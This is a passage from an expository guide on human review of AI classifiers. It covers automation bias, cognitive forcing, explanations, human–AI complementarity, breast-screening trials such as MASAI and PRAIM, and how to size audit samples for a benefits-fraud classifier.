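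The benefit also depended on how much a person enjoys mental effort, a trait Buçinca and colleagues measured as "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, participants who scored high on this trait gave a fully correct answer 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. The other participants did so 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on diabetes prediction in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones when the AI also asked them reflective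 questions. They saw the questions only after a round without them, so practice may explain part of the improvement. But reliance barely changed in another group that had the same practice and was asked for feedback instead.

Recording a judgement first can also make people defend it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 answers from 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether the AI was right. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgement.

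Both effects appear in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency decisions in which participants could answer before or after a recommendation appeared. When the recommendation was wrong, people who had already chosen correctly kept their answer in 29 cases and abandoned it in 2. Those who answered after seeing it were right in 6 cases and wrong in 6. But when the recommendation was right, people corrected a wrong first answer in only 15 cases and kept it in 51. Participants chose when to answer, so the early answers may have come from clearer cases.

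*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a different criticism, that cognitive forcing still presents information only about the machine's recommendation. A caseworker made to study the reasons for a flag learns nothing about the reasons to think the claim honest. The paper proposes building decision support around hypotheses instead, so she would see the evidence for and against both possibilities.

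### The heart-sound trial

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial that is the most direct test of whether judging first protects medical reviewers from a failing classifier. They describe the 48 participants as physicians, although 37.5% were final-year medical students. The rest were residents (40%) and experienced doctors (23%).

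Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a visual display of each sound. Half saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the recording. The others listened, recorded an answer and their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could revise. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as another sign that something had gone wrong.

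Assisted accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI, so they rejected some of its errors, but less accurate than the judge-first group had been before seeing the recommendations. That group's unassisted accuracy did not fall significantly during the trial.

Judging first did not help overall. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer in that block abandoned a correct one. With 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the groups runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points. The trial is good evidence that judging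 first is not a dependable safeguard, but much weaker evidence that it does harm.

Few participants realised that reliability had dropped. Only 12.5% mentioned it unprompted, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. In the judge-first group, participants' confidence in their unassisted answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

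The trial always presented the blocks in the same order, so the effects of declining reliability are mixed with those of fatigue and practice. It also gave participants one isolated task, with no patient to examine and little other clinical information. Nobody can tell whether the wrong recommendations or the mismatched pictures caused the result in the last block. A real system's reliability would also seldom fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline might be harder to notice, but doctors would have more time and information to help them notice it.

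### Two readers who cannot see each other's answers

Breast screening provides the best evidence on independent review, because many programmes have two people read every mammogram. In a study described in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Klompenhouwer and colleagues compared second readers who knew the first reader's decision with second readers who did not. The programme called back every woman whose mammogram the readers disagreed about.

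| | Second reader knew the first decision | Second reader did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 75.5% | 83.1% |
| Women called back | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Women called back without cancer | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

When the second reader didn't know the first reader's decision, screening found more cancers but also caused more false alarms. In a follow-up, a third reader settled the disagreements. Independent reading then found 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women and called back 2.2% of women, compared with 6.3 per 1,000 and 2.3% when the second reader knew the first decision. Nobody tested those differences statistically, and the third reader made the decisions in retrospect, but the results are consistent with arbitration removing false alarms while keeping most of the extra cancers found.

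A second reading takes a lot of labour for each extra cancer it finds. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screenings. The second reader found 82 cancers that the first had missed, about one for every 1,200 extra readings, and added 530 false positives.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that AI replaced the second radiologist in the ScreenTrustCAD trial. This halved the number of independent human readings and left cancer detection about the same, but increased arbitration by 38%.

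The same paper's experiment used AI as the first reader and let the second reader see its opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the chosen threshold produced more false positives, which the second readers' extra corrections did not offset.

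If the second reader is a language model, the order of work can influence it too. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians and an AI each proposed diagnoses, and the AI then compared them. The order made little difference to the clinicians' accuracy, which was 85% in one version and 82% in the other, according to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. But The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that when the AI answered second, its output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. The developers had told it to reason independently. A model that has read the reviewer's notes cannot give an independent opinion, so its input must not include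 the reviewer's answer.

Adding a second caseworker would save the benefits agency only slightly more than it costs. Anna, the careful reviewer in the earlier example, leaves 98 wrong flags and clears 18 real frauds. If an equally good colleague read the same 670 flags separately and a third settled their disagreements, about 51 wrong flags would remain and 5 frauds would be cleared. At the earlier prices, that would save about 2,240 and cost about 1,720 in reading time. The calculation assumes that the caseworkers' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic because they all know that the classifier flagged the file. The agency would do better to reserve second readings for files on which the first caseworker was unsure.

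### Explanations

Designers often add an explanation to a prediction, such as highlighting the words that influenced it, hoping that bad reasons will reveal a bad prediction. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 users. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly following it would not be the best strategy.

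Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On beer reviews, people who saw the prediction and the AI's confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% when highlighted words were added. Explanations written by a person did not help significantly either. Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, though most people could already see those mistakes without help.

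In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the chance of catching a mistake. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, they may do neither. In five experiments, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route.

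The highlighted route did not reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes. It did in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, because following a coloured line through a maze that size is much easier than solving it. In other experiments, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, such as when participants saw a highlighted route instead of a written list of turns. It also fell when participants earned more for correct answers.

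The two sets of results are compatible because the explanations differ in what they let a person verify. Whenever the maze AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so a person could see the mistake in the explanation. Highlighted words in a beer review don't prove whether the review is positive, so the reader still has to read the rest. Most classifier explanations are more like the highlighted words. "Unusual income pattern" gives a caseworker nothing to check, but she could spot the mistake in seconds if she saw the duplicate wage reports from the earlier example side by side.

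Some changes to a reviewer's screen alter only how often people agree with the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied the format of AI advice and whether it came with a written explanation. The formats changed how often people followed the advice (the criterion, in signal detection terms) but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong (d'). Overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The AI was right 75% of the time, so overriding at random would have introduced three errors for each one corrected.

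### Confidence displays and nudges

A calibrated confidence score can help, because it shows the reviewer where to demand more evidence. Suppose Anna receives 100 flags that are each 90% likely to be right and 100 that are each 10% likely to be right. If she cannot tell the groups apart and applies one standard to all the flags, she will make about 29 mistakes. If she upheld the first group and cleared the second without reading anything, she would make 20. If she sees the scores and adjusts her standard to each group, she can reduce her mistakes to about 13. This requires accurate scores and evidence in the file that the classifier has not already used.

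People don't always use confidence scores well. Buçinca and colleagues added a confidence message when the AI was uncertain, but it made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone. In *Engaging with AI*, displaying confidence brought people's reliance closer to the AI's accuracy. Bansal and colleagues always showed confidence with the prediction, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the score contributed.

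Showing a reviewer an uncertain prediction may be worse than showing none. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team, in which AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, while uncertain recommendations harmed performance. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it was confident about and showing its advice on the rest only when the clinician was unsure. Clinicians would then have to judge those remaining cases before seeing any advice, but mainly to decide whether they needed it.

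A nudge is a cue that steers people's attention without restricting their choices. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could choose to consult. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. As a nudge, half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating averaged the assessments of three other language models.

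The physicians who saw both cues, the AI's general accuracy and a case-by-case rating, scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the more encouraging results, but the trial did not test the cues separately. The case-by-case rating is more likely to have helped, because participants in the heart-sound trial also knew their AI's general accuracy and it did not help them. The rating draws on three additional models, so it would miss errors that all the models share and could then make a wrong recommendation look safe. Half of the recommendations contained planted errors, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a more reliable system.

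### Design advice that survives

The best-supported advice is to give the reviewer information that makes mistakes visible. For the agency, that means showing each flag on the same screen as the source documents it is based on. Case-specific confidence is worth showing if the agency has checked its calibration on recent claims. An overall accuracy figure is not a substitute, because it doesn't reflect the particular file under review and may be out of date.

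Asking reviewers for a judgement before showing them the AI's prediction is still reasonable where a wrong decision has serious consequences and the reviewer can work without the prediction, but an agency should not count on it to raise accuracy. It is more certain to be useful for measurement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's final answer matches the AI's, only a recorded first answer can show whether the AI changed her mind. If the agency records first answers and later establishes the right ones, it can count how often caseworkers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the prediction, and how often they corrected a mistake.

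The agency should also test a new screen for longer than an afternoon. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people grew more reliant on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. The article is a commentary and gives no figures, but most experiments that designers cite lasted less than an hour, while a caseworker uses the same screen every day.

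## Whether a person and a classifier together beat either alone

An agency that gives its caseworkers a classifier usually wants to know whether they decide claims more accurately with it than without it. A harder question is whether the caseworkers and the classifier together are more accurate than the classifier alone. Many studies cannot answer this because they never measure the classifier's accuracy without human review.

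### Two standards for a pair

Researchers call it augmentation when a person and a classifier together do better than the person alone. Complementarity is a higher standard, which requires the pair to do better than either alone. If a caseworker is right on 80% of claims, a classifier on 90%, and the two together on 85%, the caseworker has improved, but the agency would make fewer mistakes by letting the classifier decide.

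Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, argue that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI pairs have complementarity in mind, since otherwise they would use whichever of the two is better alone. They consider augmentation a suitable standard where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. They also point out that average accuracy can leave out what matters most. A person who slightly lowers the pair's accuracy may still be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious mistakes.

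### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a classifier and a caseworker separately judge the same 100 claims as honest or suspect. The classifier is right on 90, the caseworker is right on 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 72 claims (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) and both are wrong on 2 (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). They disagree on the remaining 26, where the classifier is right on 18 and the caseworker on 8.

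Suppose the caseworker has the final say and keeps every answer on which she and the classifier agree. The pair then gets 72 claims right, plus however many of the 26 disagreements she settles correctly. To beat the classifier's 90, she has to settle more than 18 of the 26 (69%) correctly. If she always deferred to the classifier, she would settle exactly 18 correctly, and the pair would only match the classifier's score.

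Beating her own 80 is much easier, because she only has to settle more than 8 of the 26 disagreements (31%) correctly. If she tossed a coin for each one, she would get about 13 right and the pair would reach 85%. A study that compared the pair only with the caseworker would then report a gain of five percentage points, even though she had settled the disagreements at random.

The pair beats the classifier only if more than half of the caseworker's overrides are right, because each correct override adds one correctly classified claim and each wrong override removes one. In this example, she is right in only 31% of disagreements, so overriding every time she disagrees would make the pair less accurate than the classifier alone. She has to recognise when her own answer is the right one. If she kept her answer in 6 of the 8 disagreements where she is right and gave way in 15 of the other 18,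 the pair would classify 93% of claims correctly.

Assuming that the caseworker's and the classifier's mistakes are unrelated is as optimistic here as it was for double review. Some claims, such as those with a missing document, are hard for both. In the next table, their accuracies stay at 80% and 90%, and only the share of claims that both get wrong changes.

| Claims both get wrong | Claims they disagree on | Disagreements she must settle correctly to equal the classifier | Highest accuracy the pair could reach |
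|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 67% | 100% |
| 2% (unrelated mistakes) | 26% | 69% | 98% |
| 6% | 18% | 78% | 94% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 90% |

As shared mistakes become more common, the caseworker has fewer of the classifier's errors to correct and has to be more selective about overriding it. In the last row, she is wrong on every claim that the classifier gets wrong, so the pair cannot beat the classifier however well she chooses when to override it. Improving her accuracy only on claims the classifier already gets right would not help. She is more useful if she has information the classifier lacks, for instance from speaking to the claimant.

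### What hundreds of comparisons found

For their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the full set yielded 370 comparisons. To combine results measured in different units, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. A positive g means the pair did better.

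| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the person was stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

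On average, AI helped people, but a person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Reviewing a classification is a decision task, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

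The relative accuracy of the person and the AI made a larger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. If people's mistakes in the hotel task were unrelated to the AI's, people settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, but they needed to settle 69% correctly for the pair to match the AI alone.

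Vaccaro and her co-authors hypothesize, plausibly, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, which may explain part of the pattern without any difference in judgement. If people mostly keep their own answers, a strong person starts near the higher of the two solo scores and needs only a few good corrections to pass it, while a weak person starts far below it.

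The results varied a great deal between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular agency would fare. It also isn't evidence against arrangements that researchers have seldom tried. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. Researchers have studied AI explanations and confidence scores far more often, but neither made a significant difference.

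In a newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or produces images. Nearly all of them were absent from the earlier review. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out the experiments with unusual results changed the second figure to −0.20. Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, included the AI alone, so there is much less evidence on whether pairs beat both than the total suggests.

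In the newer data, pairs did better when the person and the AI divided the work. This fits the arithmetic, because people have fewer disagreements with the AI to settle when each handles a different part of the task. However, the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments in which the work was divided may have differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The review excluded simple predictive models, so it applies more directly to language models that classify text than to fraud scores.

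The diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues is a typical case. Its 70 clinicians averaged 75% with ordinary resources, compared with 82% and 85% when they used the AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, but its lead over the clinicians who used it could be due to chance. Among clinicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The AI clearly helped the clinicians, but there was no sign that they did better with it than it did alone.

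### Radiologists who misjudged the AI's evidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) examined why a skilled person may not benefit from good advice. Radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments. The AI's predictions improved them in some cases and worsened them in others, so the radiologists gained much less than they could have.

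The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines both sources of evidence correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

A radiologist can easily mistake an AI's agreement for independent evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an abnormality before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the AI also gives 80%. If the two opinions rested on separate evidence, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both rested on the same shadow, the AI's agreement would add nothing and the probability would still be 80%, so a radiologist who concluded 94% would be counting the same evidence twice.

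Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their data that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, which is the principle behind deferral, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This reasoning can hold even if radiologists are no less skilled than the AI, because a radiologist who knows things the AI does not, such as the patient's history, may still lose some of that advantage by combining the two opinions badly. But the researchers calculated this from experimental readings and did not try the arrangement in a hospital.

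### When advice helps: the plaque study

Advice can still produce large gains when the person finds the task difficult and the AI does it well. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, studied plaque, the fatty deposits that narrow the arteries in the neck. Four radiologists read reports of MRI scans and assigned each of 400 arteries in 200 patients to one of six categories. They did this first without AI and later with advice from each of two language models, the small Qwen3-8B and the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

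| | No AI | With Qwen3-8B | With DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two junior radiologists | 61.8% | 83.1% | 87.8% |
| Two senior radiologists | 77.0% | 87.5% | 92.3% |
| Model alone | – | 81.5% | 87.4% |

The junior radiologists were 26 percentage points more accurate with DeepSeek-R1 than alone, which brought them almost exactly to the model's own accuracy, so there is little sign that their judgement added anything to the model's. The senior radiologists finished about five points above the model, which suggests that they and the model did better together than either did alone. The comparison with the model is rough, however, because Wang and colleagues tested the models on 866 arteries and the radiologists on a selected 400, with a different mix of categories.

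Of the junior radiologists' 800 readings, 33 (4.1%) were right without AI and wrong with it. The other figures imply that about 241 readings went from wrong to right with DeepSeek-R1, roughly seven times as many. The risk to a correct answer was higher than 4.1%, because only 494 of the 800 readings were right without AI, and 6.7% of those became wrong with it. In 12 of the 33 reversals, the radiologists moved an artery from a milder category, where it belonged, to the one with the highest risk of stroke.

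The AI probably did not cause all 33 reversals, since people sometimes answer differently when they reread an ambiguous report. The gains are also uncertain because the unaided readings always came first, so practice may have improved the later ones. Experts set the reference labels from the same written reports, so the study measures how well people applied the classification rules and gives little evidence of whether they would judge the scans correctly. The models' instructions spelled out those rules, which raised the small model's own accuracy from 39% to 82%. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a similar written guide would have helped the radiologists as much.

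### Two screening programmes that changed who read what

Breast screening studies have been far larger than most of the experiments on advice and have produced better results. The baseline is demanding, because two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the programmes studied.

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the risk score throughout. On examinations scored 8 or higher, the AI also marked suspicious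 areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist finished reading and turned them on. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, radiologists were instructed to call the woman back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose whether to use software with AI support. The software tagged more than half of examinations as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net", which showed an alert only after a radiologist had read the images, if she called the examination normal and the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. The comparison group was examinations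 that neither radiologist had read with the software.

| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, double reading | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, double reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The PRAIM rates in the table are estimates that adjust for which radiologists read an examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. In both studies, screening with AI found significantly more cancers, but the difference in how many women were called back could be due to chance.

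Radiologists in MASAI also made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 compared with 109,692). Most of this reduction follows from the design, because giving nine women in ten a single reading and the tenth a double reading takes an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

Earlier reports from the MASAI trial had not yet given the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18) met the trial's target of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, but it does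 not establish that it was better. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

The increase in the share of cancers found should be interpreted with some caution. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light during the follow-up period. Some may be dangerous cancers caught a round early, which is the purpose of screening, and others may never have caused harm, but both kinds raise the share found. Hernström and colleagues give some reassurance. They found that AI-supported screening detected more small invasive cancers and more high-grade early ones, but no more of the low-grade early cancers that are least likely to progress.

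PRAIM is weaker evidence because nobody assigned examinations to the groups at random, and some radiologists preferred the AI software for examinations already tagged as normal. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and the AI group had more women called back (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4). The claim that AI caused no extra false alarms therefore depends on the adjustment. About 60% of the additional cancers, which numbered one per 1,000 women, were an early, non-invasive type that may never become dangerous. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

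PRAIM's saving in work is hypothetical, since every examination still had two readers. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations the AI tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The researchers calculated that leaving the tagged examinations unread would have cut the number of readings by 57%, with detection still about 17% above that of double reading. It would also have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found in those examinations.

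Neither study included a group screened by AI alone, so neither tested whether a radiologist and AI together beat the AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports results for AI alone, though from a different system, on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared in the following 39 months, while the first human reader found 43.7%. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the reader. If the Swedish and German systems are similarly accurate, a radiologist working with one would have to perform well to beat the system alone.

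### Why changing the workflow can work better than adding advice

These results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. MASAI and PRAIM compared people using AI with people working without it, and in the meta-analyses, people also usually do better with AI advice than without it. The screening studies also changed which examinations got the most attention, which can improve accuracy without anyone becoming better at judging the AI.

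In the earlier example, the classifier is right on 90 of 100 claims and the caseworker on 80. Suppose the classifier is right on 78 of the 80 claims where it is confident (97.5%) and on 12 of the other 20 (60%). The agency could let the classifier decide the confident 80 and give the other 20 to the caseworker without showing her a prediction. If she is still right on 80% of those, the pair gets 78 + 16 = 94 claims right, which is more than either gets alone, and nobody has to settle a disagreement. For the pair to beat the classifier alone, she only needs to be right on more than 60% of the claims she receives, although those claims may well be harder for her than the rest.

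In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every examination, but a second reading was reserved for the tenth that the AI scored as riskiest. A second reader who looks at every examination spends most of her time on women who do not have cancer. The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from limiting second readings, because it also gave radiologists risk scores and marks on the images, and instructed them to call back the riskiest cases.

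PRAIM's safety net directed attention even more narrowly. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, and found 204 cancers as a result. At least one alert in eleven therefore concerned a woman with cancer whose examination a radiologist had just called normal. Across the whole programme, the rate was about one woman in 160. Alerts that are right this often give a radiologist good reason to look again, and the safety net does not affect her reading of the other examinations. In the heart-sound trial, by contrast, participants saw a recommendation on every recording, including long runs in which at least half the recommendations were wrong.

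Another design hides the AI's results from the radiologists so that the results can't influence their readings. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the ScreenTrustCAD study used the AI this way, as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists. If the AI's score passed a set limit, the examination went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. A single radiologist therefore could not dismiss an examination the AI had flagged, though the people at the meeting still had to judge it.

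The benefits agency already has a workflow of this kind if caseworkers review only the flags. Its classifier alone is right on 94.9% of the 10,000 claims. A caseworker who errs on one claim in ten would get 90% right if she decided them all. If she reviews only the 670 flagged claims and errs at the same rate, the agency gets 9,913 claims right, or 99.1%. Even with Ben, who lets half of the wrong flags stand, the agency would get 97.3% right.

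The agency achieves complementarity easily because 73% of the flags are wrong, which means even a random override would be right more than half the time. With a better classifier, if only 5% of flags were wrong, a random override would be right just 5% of the time. If Anna kept her original criterion, she would then clear more real frauds than wrong flags, and the agency would be more accurate without her. An agency that improves its classifier therefore has to recheck whether its reviewers' overrides are right more than half the time.

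## Auditing a classifier by checking a sample

The benefits agency's caseworkers read only the 670 flagged claims, so they never see the frauds the classifier missed. To estimate how many it missed, the agency has to draw an audit sample that includes unflagged claims.

### The steps of an audit

An audit of the fraud classifier could go as follows:

1. The agency writes a definition of fraud, with examples of borderline claims, so that everyone labels by the same standard.
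2. It sets a limit, such as the lowest recall it will accept, and decides what to do if the classifier falls short.
3. It draws claims at random from both the flagged and the unflagged ones.
4. It removes the predictions and scores, and shuffles the claims together.
5. Two auditors label each claim without seeing each other's answers.
6. A third auditor settles the disagreements, and the agency keeps the original answers on record.
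7. The agency estimates the error rates with an interval around each, and acts on the limit it set.

The agency has to set the limit before it sees the results, because managers who have already seen a disappointing figure can usually find a reason to accept it. If the classifier falls short, the agency might lower the threshold, retrain the classifier or reopen old claims.

Removing the predictions protects the audit from automation bias, which affects auditors as well as caseworkers. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people look for faults in an AI shopping assistant, with and without help from other AI agents. With help, the average share of attempts that provoked a fault rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but participants often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. AI can therefore help people find errors, but an auditor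 who reads its opinion first gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

### Looking for fraud among the unflagged claims

Estimating precision takes fairly little labeling. If auditors label 300 of the 670 flags, the agency will know the classifier's precision to within about four percentage points.

Recall is much harder to estimate, because only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged claims are fraudulent. A random sample of 300 unflagged claims will contain none of those 20 about 52% of the time, so an agency that found no fraud in its sample might wrongly conclude that the classifier misses none.

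If a share p of the unflagged claims is fraudulent, the chance that n random unflagged claims include no fraud is about (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the agency checks 300 claims and finds no fraud, it can be 95% confident that less than 3/300, or 1%, of the unflagged claims are fraudulent. But 1% of the 9,330 unflagged claims is about 93 claims. If the classifier caught 180 frauds and missed 93, its recall would be 66%, not 90%.

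Larger samples give better guarantees if they contain no fraud, but they are also less likely to contain none.

| Unflagged claims checked, no fraud found | Most frauds missed (95% confidence) | Lowest recall | Chance of finding none when there are 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 93 | 66% | 52% |
| 600 | 47 | 79% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 87% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 9 | 95% | under 0.1% |

The limit therefore determines the sample size. If the agency requires evidence that recall is at least 80%, a sample of 300 is always too small. A classifier whose true recall is 90% would need a sample of roughly 2,700 unflagged claims to have about an 80% chance of passing. Reading them would cost 5,400 at the earlier price of 2 per claim, while the 20 missed frauds cost 2,000. The audit is worth that much only if its result also applies to later claims. The agency can spread the work by checking 300 claims a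 month and combining the results, as long as the classifier and the mix of claims stay the same.

A stratified sample can give a more precise estimate for the same reading time. The agency divides the claims into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 930 unflagged claims scored just below the threshold and include 15 of the 20 missed frauds, while the other 8,400 include the remaining five. If auditors read 300 claims from each group, their estimate of missed frauds is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,000.

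The agency must then multiply each group's fraud rate by the number of claims in that group and add the results. On average, the 600 claims would include about five frauds, or 0.8%. Applying that rate to all 9,330 claims would give an estimate of 78 missed frauds, which is too high because the sample contains a disproportionate number of claims from the suspicious group. The group with low scores still needs its own sample, since only that sample can reveal frauds that the classifier classified as honest with high confidence.

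### The elusion test in legal document review

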